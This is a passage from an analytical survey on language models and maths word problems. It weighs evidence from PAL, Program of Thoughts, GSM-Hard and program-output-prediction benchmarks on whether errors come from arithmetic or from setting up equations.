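The answer key is another weakness, because Gao and colleagues made most of it with Codex's own programs. If a program had answered the original question correctly, they put the new number into it and recorded the result as the new correct answer. For the remaining questions they sampled more programs, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A program that was right by accident on the original question could therefore have added a wrong answer to the key, and Codex could later have been marked correct for giving the same wrong answer. They checked 25 programs and found none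 that had been right by accident. Such a small check could miss an error rate of several per cent, but not one large enough to explain a lead of 38 points.

Besides affecting the arithmetic, the larger numbers seem to have led Codex to write some different, worse programs. Its score fell from 72.0% on the original questions to 61.2% on the altered ones, even though Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as one-digit ones. Codex's programs for the original questions had supplied most of the key, so if it had written the same programs for the altered questions, it should have scored about as well as before.

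### Making the model run its own program

When a model writes a program instead of a chain of thought, its working takes a different form and an interpreter does the calculating. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then write the result itself, instead of having Python run the program. In one example in the prompt, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The example gave a complete program for adding these up, followed by `ans = 9`. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K this way, only 3.5 points more than with direct answers and 48.8 points less than when Python ran the programs.

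The formula from the first section shows why this isolates what the interpreter contributes. Leave out lucky answers. Let F_p be the share of problems for which the model writes a correct program, F_w the share for which its written working sets up the right calculation, and E the share of correct calculations that it evaluates correctly. Programs run by Python then score F_p, and written working scores F_w·E, so the difference between them is

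gap = F_p − F_w·E

This gap can be positive even if the model never makes an arithmetic mistake, provided it is better at writing programs than at explaining its steps in words. But when the model runs its own programs, F_p takes the place of F_w and the gap becomes

gap = F_p·(1 − E)

The gap disappears if the model calculates perfectly. If Codex's programs were equally good in both runs, then with F_p = 0.720 and a score of 0.232, E is about 0.32, so Codex found the right value for roughly a third of its correct programs.

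Still, the test is hard. Shawn's program defines variables for the toys from each parent, the total received and the final total, but it never states the values of the last two, so Codex had to do all the additions before writing the 9. Codex solved 65.6% of the same problems with a chain of thought, where it writes down each value as it goes. The 23.2% therefore shows that Codex was bad at running a whole program in one go, not that it couldn't do the separate calculations.

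A test by Wei and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used Python to recalculate the equations in Codex's finished chains of thought and carried the corrected values into later steps. This raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to rigid matching rules that missed some of the calculations, so better rules might have raised the score more. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that single-step arithmetic was Codex's main weakness on problems with such small numbers.

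### Steps, equations and variable names

Writing a program in steps also helps the model set up the calculation. Gao and colleagues asked Codex for a one-line expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, instead of a multi-line program. Python still did all the calculating, but the GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 71.6% to 45.8%, when Codex wrote a single equation, but a drop of only 3.3 points on the simpler SVAMP problems. Since Python makes no arithmetic mistakes, the lost points on GSM8K must come from wrong expressions.

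Wei and colleagues had already tried equations without an interpreter. They prompted LaMDA to write only an equation and then its own answer:

| Problems | Direct answer | Equation, then answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 29.5% | 35.1% | 36.7% |
| ASDiv | 40.1% | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| MAWPS | 43.2% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 5.4% | 14.3% |

The equation helped on the three easier collections, where most problems take one or two steps. On SVAMP and ASDiv it did nearly as well as a full chain of thought. It didn't help on GSM8K, which Wei and colleagues think has questions too complicated for the model to turn directly into an equation, like the one about Mike's ping-pong score. When reasoning in words, LaMDA could first work out that 25% more than 4 points is 5 points, and then add the two scores.

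Variable names give further evidence that programs help the model understand the problem. Python returns the same result whether a variable is called `money_left` or `e`. Yet when Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in their examples with single letters, the average score on mathematical problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall on GSM8K, from 71.6% to 60.2%. The names can only have helped Codex while it was writing the program, by showing what each number stood for.

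### Financial reports and long calculations

Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on more realistic numbers. Their method, Program of Thoughts, is very similar to PAL, and the two scored within half a point of each other on GSM8K. Across seven datasets, Codex averaged 42.7% with direct answers, 56.7% with a chain of thought and 68.9% with programs.

The largest gains came on questions about financial reports, where the figures often run into the millions. On one such set, FinQA, Codex scored 25.6% answering directly, 40.4% with a chain of thought and 64.5% with programs. Chen and colleagues accepted any chain-of-thought answer within 0.1% of the correct one, so small rounding errors do not explain its low score. Programs also raised the FinQA score of GPT-4, a much stronger model, from 58.2% to 74.0%. On SVAMP, which has small numbers and short calculations, they raised GPT-4's score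 only from 97.0% to 97.4%.

Long calculations cause trouble even if each step is fairly easy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a problem that repeats a step 50 times. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. A program needs only a short loop, and its length hardly changes if the number of repetitions goes up to 5,000.

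As with *Līla*, some of the advantage came from tools more powerful than a calculator. Codex could, for example, use SymPy, the algebra package, to solve a cubic equation. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions in AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, by type and found that programs helped most with solving equations, repeated steps, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. On the questions they classed as arithmetic, programs and chains of thought did about equally well.

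When Python does the calculating, nearly all the remaining mistakes are in how the model sets up the problem. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% of them the program used a wrong value from the report, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.

### Why the advantage does not prove an inability to calculate

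Codex got 93.1% of one-operation problems right when it gave the answers directly, so language models can do some arithmetic. The evidence suggests that they calculate much less reliably than Python when the numbers are large or there are many steps. However, the accuracy gap between writing equations and giving final numbers is a poor measure of how bad a model's arithmetic is, because other things also affect the gap.

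One of these is the number of tokens. Writing a program gives the model many more forward passes before the result than answering directly does. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra passes help by themselves by prompting LaMDA to write a row of dots, as long as the problem's equation, before its answer. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly. This is weak evidence, because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots and an equation is short. Codex's failure to run its own programs is better evidence, because it had already written a full program and gained almost nothing from it.

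Tokens that record intermediate values do help, as the jump from 19.7% to 65.6% on GSM8K shows. This makes the *Līla* result hard to interpret, because Mishra and colleagues compared a program with a bare number. Their gap of 0.228 combines the benefit of working in steps with the benefit of having Python do the calculations, and the averages don't separate the two. A third option, in which the model wrote its own working, would have helped to separate them.

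Training on code matters too. Codex was trained on a great deal of it, and Mishra and colleagues chose GPT-Neo because its training data included code as well as ordinary text. *Līla* also contains an average of 2.7 programs per question, so the model may have been trained on more varied programs than answers. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of several models on GSM-Hard in which the score for programs rose with the share of code in the training data. More code in training can widen the gap between programs and written answers without making the model worse at arithmetic.

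Weak programmers show the same thing from the other side. Gao and colleagues also tried three general-purpose models from OpenAI on GSM8K:

| Output | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 26.5% | 46.9% | 65.3% |
| Program run by Python | 8.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

A higher score for programs doesn't prove that a model can't calculate, because the score also depends on how well the model writes programs. In the first column, text-davinci-001 scored higher with written solutions than with programs, presumably because it wrote bad programs. The lead for programs is also much smaller with text-davinci-003 than with text-davinci-002, mostly because the newer model's written solutions are much better.

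The choice of examples in the prompt can also bias the comparison. Chen and colleagues usually wrote 10 to 20 example programs for a dataset and kept the four to eight that worked best on a small validation set. Gao and colleagues instead based their programs on example problems that earlier researchers had used for chains of thought. They found a similar advantage for programs on GSM8K, so the choice of examples is unlikely to be the main cause on that dataset.

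These objections make the large gap in *Līla* hard to interpret, but they weaken the GSM-Hard result much less. On GSM-Hard, Codex wrote out its steps in both conditions, its programs scored 61.2%, and much of its reasoning stayed the same when the numbers grew. Poor arithmetic on large numbers is the simplest explanation for most of the gap between the two conditions. Properly measuring how much it contributes requires scoring the equation and the calculation separately.

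### Has the gap closed?

For ordinary school problems it mostly has, as long as the model can write out its steps. Lin (2025), in *Program of Equations Thoughts to Solve Algebra Word Problems*, repeated the comparison between chains of thought and PAL with newer models, taking the most common answer from 40 attempts at each problem:

| Model | GSM8K, chain of thought | GSM8K, program | GSM-Hard, chain of thought | GSM-Hard, program |
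|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 79.3% | 45.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.1% | 82.5% | 42.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.8% | 78.3% | 38.7% | 44.5% |

On GSM8K, two of the three models did slightly better without Python. Voting partly explains this, since occasional arithmetic slips are unlikely to produce the same wrong number repeatedly. When Gao and colleagues took a vote over 40 Codex attempts, the advantage of using programs on GSM8K shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. But voting did not close the gap on GSM-Hard, where GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B still scored about 20 points higher with programs. Llama-3-8B gained less from programs, and its low score with them suggests that it often failed to write a correct one.

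In November 2026, models still solved more large-number problems by writing Lean programs than by writing out a chain of thought. Liu and Ran also tested two models stronger than the fine-tuned ones described in the previous section, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, after showing them a single example. They turned off extended internal reasoning, so each model wrote either a fairly ordinary chain of thought or a Lean program. On 2,000 problems with two to six operations on three- to six-digit numbers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved about 89% with a chain of thought and 98% with Lean. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 71% with a chain of thought and 97% with Lean.

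Qwen3.5-27B's chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer, which the averages don't show. On problems with six operations, it was 87% with three-digit numbers, 82% with four-digit numbers, 31% with five and 21% with six. The accuracy of its Lean programs stayed between 92% and 98%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much steadier and still solved 76% of the hardest problems with a chain of thought, so two recent models can differ greatly in how well they do written arithmetic.

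For the smaller models that Liu and Ran fine-tuned, the main experiment limited a chain of thought to 256 tokens and a Lean program to 384. Since 256 tokens leave little room to write out the multiplication of six-digit numbers, especially several times, part of the gap for those models may reflect the limit. On Math401, an arithmetic test with no such systematic increase in difficulty, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 80.3% with a chain of thought and 80.7% with Lean, a difference of one problem in 300. About 16% of its Lean programs failed to run, which must have offset much of the gain from exact arithmetic.

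How well a model appears to multiply depends heavily on how much reasoning it writes first. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models bare calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. The models did well at addition however little they reasoned. In multiplication and division, the models that did no extended reasoning did very poorly, and none of them scored above 60% on a measure of the share of digits that are right before the first mistake. Results improved only when models could write a large number of reasoning tokens.

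To reach this accuracy on the harder operations, the models wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, where a program needs one short line. Kreitner and colleagues argue that this makes calculations with many steps impractical. They treat the scores as upper limits because they could not check whether the companies' systems secretly used tools, although the written reasoning looked like working by hand.

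Extended reasoning has narrowed the gap for single calculations, but direct answers to hard multiplications remain poor. It is less clear how much of the gap remains on long word problems with large numbers, because Liu and Ran compared both outputs with reasoning switched off, while Kreitner and colleagues left it on but didn't ask for programs.

A fair comparison has also become harder to design. Codex wrote its program straight after reading the question, so it had no chance to work out the answer first. The three models in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), each with a limit of 131,072 tokens, write a reasoning trace before any code. A model like this could solve the whole problem in its trace and then write a program that only prints the answer, leaving Python no calculation to do.

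Mistakes can get into programs in the same way. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that alternate between text and code, make an arithmetic error in the text, and then copy the wrong value into the program as a fixed number. The interpreter cannot detect the error. One remedy is to train a model to reason in code from the start. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.8% on mathematical problems, 10.6 points more than Qwen3-1.7B.

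## Scoring the equation and the calculation separately

When a model solves more problems by writing programs than by writing answers, the difference in scores does not show which step went wrong in the written answers. Two recent studies graded the equations and the calculations separately, and their findings seem to contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues found that the main obstacle for models on GSM8K is calculation, while Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concluded that it is setting up the equations. Both tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies differ mainly in how much the model had to calculate at once.

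### Four versions of each problem

Cheng and colleagues put every GSM8K test problem into the four forms they used for the problem about Weng's babysitting: the original question, the bare calculation, the question with an expression as its answer, and the same question with letters instead of numbers. They did the same with SVAMP. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. At first, they told the models to answer without showing any reasoning.

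SVAMP includes an expression for each problem, but GSM8K has only worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replace the numbers in each GSM8K question with letters and condense the solution into one expression. Software then put the original numbers back and checked that the expression gave the known answer, and the researchers corrected the failures by hand. In one problem, each of Jerry's red chickens lays x eggs a day and each white one lays y. He collects z eggs a day and has u more white chickens than red. The model being tested has to write the number of red chickens as (z − u·y)/(x + y).

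On GSM8K, the models consistently made fewer mistakes writing expressions than evaluating them. Llama-3 8B directly wrote a correct expression for 45.7% of the problems that used letters, and Qwen2.5-32B did so for 76.8%.

The pattern was different on SVAMP, where each problem takes only one operation. Even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did the calculations well, often better than they wrote the expressions. Models struggled when they had to combine several operations without writing anything down. Llama-3 8B struggled with as few as two. Only 16.5% of its direct answers were right on short word problems that needed two additions or subtractions of whole numbers up to 50, such as buying some stamps and then losing others.

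### What a chain of thought adds

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests and let the models reason in writing for up to 512 tokens. The table gives the number of percentage points that this added on GSM8K:

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
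| Numerical expression | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic expression | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought improved calculation far more than formulation, even when formulation had room to improve. Qwen2.5-32B got 23% of the symbolic expressions wrong when it answered directly, and chain of thought reduced that by only about one percentage point.

Because scores must lie between 0% and 100%, Llama-3 8B's gain of 64.8 points means that it evaluated at most 35.2% of the GSM8K expressions correctly when it answered directly, and at least 64.8% with a chain of thought. Its score for symbolic expressions rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. If the problems with letters are a fair measure of formulation, calculation was this model's weaker skill without written steps but its stronger one with them.

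There is reason to doubt that they are. With a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B also solved at least 64.8% of the original problems, more than the share it could express in letters. Unless it was very lucky, it must have set up some problems correctly in steps but failed to write them as a single formula. In the problem about Jerry's chickens, for example, a model could reason correctly about the eggs and still make a mistake in the algebra needed to rearrange everything into (z − u·y)/(x + y).

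Codex set up many more problems correctly when it wrote a program with several lines than when it wrote a single expression. Cheng and colleagues' models could reason in steps but had to end with a single expression, so the test leaves out part of the benefit of working over several lines. This matters for the claim that a chain of thought does little for formulation.

The average gain of 17.6 points for numerical expressions has a different weakness. Software graded these expressions by their value, so a model could have passed by working out in its chain of thought that Weng earns $10 and then writing only "10" as its expression. This shortcut doesn't work when letters replace the numbers, which may be one reason the gain was smaller for those expressions.

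Independent evidence supports the larger claim that written steps mainly help with calculation. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompted several models to write a Python program as a plan for each problem. The model then either answered straight after the plan or worked through it step by step, and in a third condition Python ran the program. On GSM8K and a version with larger numbers, the plan alone produced little of the improvement over direct answers. Most of the improvement appeared only when the model also worked through the plan, and running the program in Python usually did better still. The programs may have differed in quality between conditions, because Sprague and colleagues used a different prompt, from PAL, when Python ran them.

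They also looked at MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. As much as 95% of the gain from a chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

### Training on chains of equations

Chung and Toshniwal removed the words from GSM8K's worked solutions, kept only the equations, and wrote these in three formats. In the numeric format, the calculation of Weng's pay is `12/60 = 0.2, 0.2 × 50 = 10`. In the symbolic format, it is `v0/v1 = v2, v2 × v3 = v4`, with a list of the values. The semantic format uses descriptive names, as in `hourly_rate/minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute`. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each format, on about 7,300 problems.

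They then measured each copy's model-calculated and equation-calculated accuracy on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with the numbers and story details changed.

| Training format | GSM8K, model-calculated | GSM8K, equation-calculated | GSM-Symbolic, model-calculated | GSM-Symbolic, equation-calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 67.85% | 67.63% | 63.68% | 65.70% |
| Symbolic | 52.46% | 58.91% | 46.66% | 57.84% |
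| Semantic | 66.41% | 60.50% | 62.54% | 64.00% |

Chung and Toshniwal write that accuracy when software calculates the model's equations "often matches or exceeds" the model's own accuracy, and conclude that the main problem is wrong equations rather than wrong arithmetic. On GSM8K, this is true of only two of the three formats. The numeric format's two scores are nearly equal, differing by 0.22 points, or about three problems. The symbolic format gains 6.5 points when software does the calculating, but the semantic format loses 5.9. On GSM-Symbolic, all three formats gain, from 1.5 to 11.2 points.

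The argument also needs some correction, because "matches or exceeds" covers two results that support opposite conclusions. If the software and the model score the same, a calculator would not have helped, which is good evidence that arithmetic is not the problem. If the software scores higher, the model wrote correct equations but got their values wrong, which is evidence of arithmetic errors.

Their conclusion still follows from how low the scores are. The best equation-calculated accuracy on GSM8K is 67.63%, so about a third of the chains did not lead to a right answer even when software did the arithmetic. For the symbolic format, a calculator adds 6.5 points but leaves 41% of the problems unsolved.

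The drop for the semantic format is harder to explain. A calculator can only lower the score if the model reaches right answers from equations that evaluate to wrong ones, or that don't evaluate at all. In the formula from the first section, L is the share of wrong equations that still come with the right number. Here F is 0.605 and A is 0.6641. Even if the model evaluated every correct chain perfectly (E = 1), L would have to be at least

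(0.6641 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) ≈ 0.15

That is far too high for lucky guesses at free-form numbers. The model may sometimes have given the same quantity two slightly different names, which would prevent the software from linking the equations, though the model might still find the answer. If so, the software counted some sound reasoning as bad formulation.

The training format probably caused some of the formulation errors too, which is part of why formulation is the bottleneck in these experiments. Before fine-tuning, the same model solved 83.24% of the GSM8K problems with an ordinary chain of thought. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's full solutions lowered this to 76.95%, and removing the words from those solutions lowered it to 67.85% at best. Chung and Toshniwal attribute the whole drop to the missing explanations, but accuracy fell by about 6 points even with the explanations included. The further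 drop of about 9 points without them suggests that this model, like LaMDA in 2022, can set up more problems when it can use words.

### Why the two conclusions differ

One of Chung and Toshniwal's examples makes the difference clear. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as that. How much more does she need? In the numeric format, a model writes

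100/2 = 50
15 × 2 = 30
100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5

When a model writes out its steps, each result is in the text before the model has to use it. In the direct calculation test that Cheng and colleagues used, the model would see the whole expression, 100 − 100/2 − 15 × 2 − 15, and have to write 5 immediately. It would have to work out the 50 and the 30 without writing them down. Both tests measure arithmetic, but the direct test is much harder.

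E, the share of correct equations that a model evaluates correctly, can therefore vary for the same model, depending on how it does the evaluation. Suppose a model formulates 68% of problems correctly and never reaches a right answer from a wrong equation. If it has to evaluate each expression in one step and succeeds 35% of the time, it solves 0.68 × 0.35, or about 24% of the problems. A calculator would add 44 points, while perfect formulation would add only 11. If the same model writes out its intermediate results and evaluates nearly everything correctly, it solves about 68%. A calculator would then add almost nothing, and perfect formulation would add 32 points. The two studies' conclusions could both be true of this model.

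### Recomputing written steps

If this explanation is right, correcting the arithmetic in an ordinary chain of thought should not help a capable model much. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues had already tried this in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022). In their example, a model writes "5 + 5 = 11. 11 * 2 = 22". The software recalculates the first equation, replaces 11 with 10 in both equations, and gets 20. The model's choice of operations stays the same.

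Wei and colleagues did this for five models and found the small gain for Codex described in the previous section. Magister and colleagues did it for T5 XXL, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on chains of thought written by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The last column divides the first score by the second. If few answers are right by luck and the software catches every calculation error, this ratio estimates E for written steps.

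| Model | GSM8K, own arithmetic | GSM8K, recomputed | Estimated E |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.64 |
| T5 XXL, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 38.2% | 0.58 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 14.3% | 17.8% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 46.9% | 49.6% | 0.95 |
| Codex | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.96 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.9% | 58.6% | 0.97 |

The calculator raised PaLM's score by 1.7 points and Codex's by 2.3. PaLM still got 41% of the problems wrong, and better arithmetic would not have fixed most of them. As early as 2022, setting up the right equations was the main difficulty on GSM8K for models this capable, provided they could write out their steps.

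By contrast, the smaller T5 XXL set up 38% of the problems correctly but got the arithmetic wrong in more than two in five of those. A calculator helped UL2, another smaller model, very little on GSM8K because its score was so low. On the simpler problems in MAWPS, recomputing the arithmetic raised UL2's score from 19.1% to 42.7%, while the three strongest models gained less than one point. Magister and colleagues suggest that weak arithmetic may limit how much small models can learn from a large model's reasoning.

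Recomputing can also introduce errors. On ASDiv, another set of simple problems, the calculator lowered PaLM's score from 73.9% to 72.6%, and GPT-3's and Codex's scores slightly. A working calculator gives the right result for a correct equation, so the fault presumably lies in how the software finds equations and carries results forward. It matches strings of text, so it can't distinguish an 11 in the question from an 11 produced by a mistaken sum. The gains in the table are therefore probably somewhat too small, though not by enough to make arithmetic the main problem for Codex or PaLM on GSM8K.

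### How the size of the numbers changes the result

GSM8K mostly uses small numbers, and larger ones can make calculation the weaker skill again even when a model writes out its steps. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) takes 100 GSM8K questions with whole numbers below 100 and no division, and generates 50 versions of each at six levels of difficulty. At the first level, each new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. At the sixth, the new numbers run from 1 million to 10 million. For example, one original question has Judy teaching 5 dance classes a day, and a sixth-level version has her teaching 3,124,213. When an answer involved multiplication, the researchers enlarged the numbers on only one side of it to keep the results manageable.

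The models reasoned step by step. When a final answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into Python, mistakes of logic included. If the program then gave the right answer, Shrestha and colleagues blamed the arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise they counted a logical error. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not the question itself, because it tended to repair bad reasoning when it could see the whole problem. They checked 200 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The table gives the percentage of problems with each kind of error:

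| Model | Original numbers, logical | Original numbers, arithmetic or copying | Numbers in the millions, logical | Numbers in the millions, arithmetic or copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 2 | 19.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 3 | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 0 | 17.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 0 | 9.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

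With the original numbers, every model in the table makes more logical errors than arithmetic ones, which fits the results from recomputing written steps. With numbers in the millions, Llama 3.2 3B makes more than three times as many arithmetic errors as logical ones. These figures probably understate the arithmetic errors, because a solution with both kinds of error counts as a logical error. Larger numbers hardly affected o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, although Shrestha and colleagues tested it on only 100 problems per level. It wrote about 580 tokens per problem at the highest level and about 250 for the original questions.

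Larger numbers also made the reasoning worse. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 24.3% of the problems at the first level and 38.5% at the sixth, though the stories and operations were the same. Codex's programs got worse similarly on GSM-Hard. But the models could often find the right approach. On problems with numbers in the millions, Gemma used correct logic for 59% of them when it had one attempt at each, and for 94% in at least one of 48 attempts. The numbers in a problem can therefore affect how a model sets it up as well as how it calculates, so formulation and execution are not fully independent.

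### Harder problems and stronger models

Stronger models make few mistakes on school problems, so researchers need harder ones to see where they fail. The errors they find depend largely on the problems they choose. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, found more procedural slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, than conceptual errors in solutions by four models. But they chose tasks that models tend to fail, including multiplying two five-digit numbers, which doesn't require setting up an equation. GPT-4o got 2 of 30 such products right, while OpenAI's o1 got all 30. On word problems that led to quadratic equations, GPT-4o solved 25 of 30, and the other three models solved all of them.

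Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, made formulation harder instead. They rewrote competition mathematics problems as stories about energy systems or drones, and in a second version they also hid some of the conditions. For example, the story might say that 300 different pairs of indicator lights are possible, without mentioning that there are 25 lights. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition, GPT-5 solved 90.0% in the original form, 80.0% as stories and 66.7% with hidden conditions. The set has only 30 problems, but all the other leading models in the study also did worse on the stories.

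Wrong formulation caused most of the errors. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly on average, and when it did, it reached the right answer 82.7% of the time. The second figure is a poor measure of arithmetic, because solving a correctly formulated problem can require far more than evaluating an expression. For example, one problem, presented as a story about drones, is to count the triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. After extracting this question from the story, a model still has to find a way to solve it.

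Cao and colleagues also tried to teach models the formulation skill they lacked. Fine-tuning models on whole problems in story form improved their scores, but training a separate model only to turn stories into mathematical problems did not help. This suggests that formulation may not be easy to teach separately, even though it can be graded that way.

### Limits of separate scores

Because the same expression can be written in many forms, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer in their symbolic test was equivalent to the reference. It agreed with human judgments on 94% of 120 samples, which leaves about seven disagreements. In one, the reference was (12/x)·y and GPT-4o-mini accepted y·12, which leaves out x. In another, it accepted x·(1 − y/100)·z where the reference was xz·((1 − y)/100). The researchers marked this answer wrong, but if y is a percentage discount,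 the answer is correct and the reference is wrong. An error rate of around 6% could change the small gains from a chain of thought, such as the 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but it could not account for a gap of 50 points between the gains in calculation and in formulation.

The choice of letters also has a small effect. Cheng and colleagues normally used x, y, z and so on in a fixed order. When they replaced these with random letters, Llama-3 8B's direct score fell from 45.7% to 41.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 61.5% to 58.0%. Changing the letters doesn't change the structure of a problem, so some of the errors in this test come from handling symbols rather than misunderstanding the story.

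A more basic problem with testing the skills in separate prompts is that a model may calculate differently within a solution than when it is given the calculation alone. Shrestha and colleagues took calculations that models had got wrong while solving word problems and gave them to the same models in isolation. They report that the models did significantly better. This overstates the effect, since they retested only the failures, and some of those would probably have come out right after any change of wording. Still, a score for isolated calculations may be a poor guide to a model's arithmetic in word problems.

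The same applies to formulation. A model that writes 12 × (50/60) when a prompt asks for an expression may not use that expression when another prompt asks for the amount. Grading the outputs cannot show whether it does, so Cheng and colleagues also looked inside the networks.

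## Carrying out a procedure that is fully spelled out

Researchers can remove formulation from the test by giving the model a complete program or list of instructions, so that it only has to work out the result. A 2021 experiment did this with a 137-billion-parameter language model that could already write working programs. After fine-tuning, the model solved 81% of a set of maths word problems by writing Python, where a problem counted as solved if any of the model's attempts worked. But when the researchers showed it short, correct Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input, it was right only 16% of the time.

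Adding two examples of the function's inputs and outputs raised this to 29%. With the same two examples and no code, the model still scored 27%, so it was apparently guessing from the pattern in the examples and making little use of the code. Fine-tuning it to predict outputs raised the score with code alone to only 21%.

### How far the gap has closed

*CRUXEval* (2024) turned this task into a standard test with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The best open models of the time predicted 44% of the outputs correctly. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99.1% accuracy for two of the strongest newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 684 of the functions.

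They then tested the models on the same functions with ten new inputs each. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99.4%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6% and got all ten inputs right for only 56% of the functions. GPT-5.2 also lost more than 20 points when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. GPT-5.2 may have partly memorised the published questions. However, the models ran at their default settings, so they may have done very different amounts of reasoning. The smaller GPT-5 Nano also stayed at about 97% on both old and new inputs.

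CRUXEval also tests arithmetic only loosely. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on step-by-step records of running programs and predicts 85.0% of the outputs correctly. Strings of text make up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers, and whole numbers make up only 11% of them.

Longer programs are much harder. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from Python and C++ programs and gave each program one input that makes it run briefly and one that makes it run longer. One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a few counts at each character. The short input has 5 characters and the long one has 1,002, for which the program prints 251,502. They also asked for the values of certain variables partway through a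 loop in the long run, and again just after the loop. The models had no tools. These are percentages of correct answers, with missing responses counted as wrong:

| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
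| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By October 2026, models had nearly closed the gap on short runs if they could reason at length first. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as the 2021 model had, but on harder programs.

The longer inputs changed the values and the length of the answers as well as the number of steps, but models clearly did worse on them. In 2,397 comparisons where a model saw the same Python program with both inputs, it was right on the shorter input and wrong on the longer one 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports a similar fall in average accuracy, from 72% on its simpler problems to 36% on its more complex ones. The hardest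 program Chen, Bucur and colleagues used was a routine from a software library for analysing networks. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the others answered none correctly.

### Up to 95 steps of arithmetic

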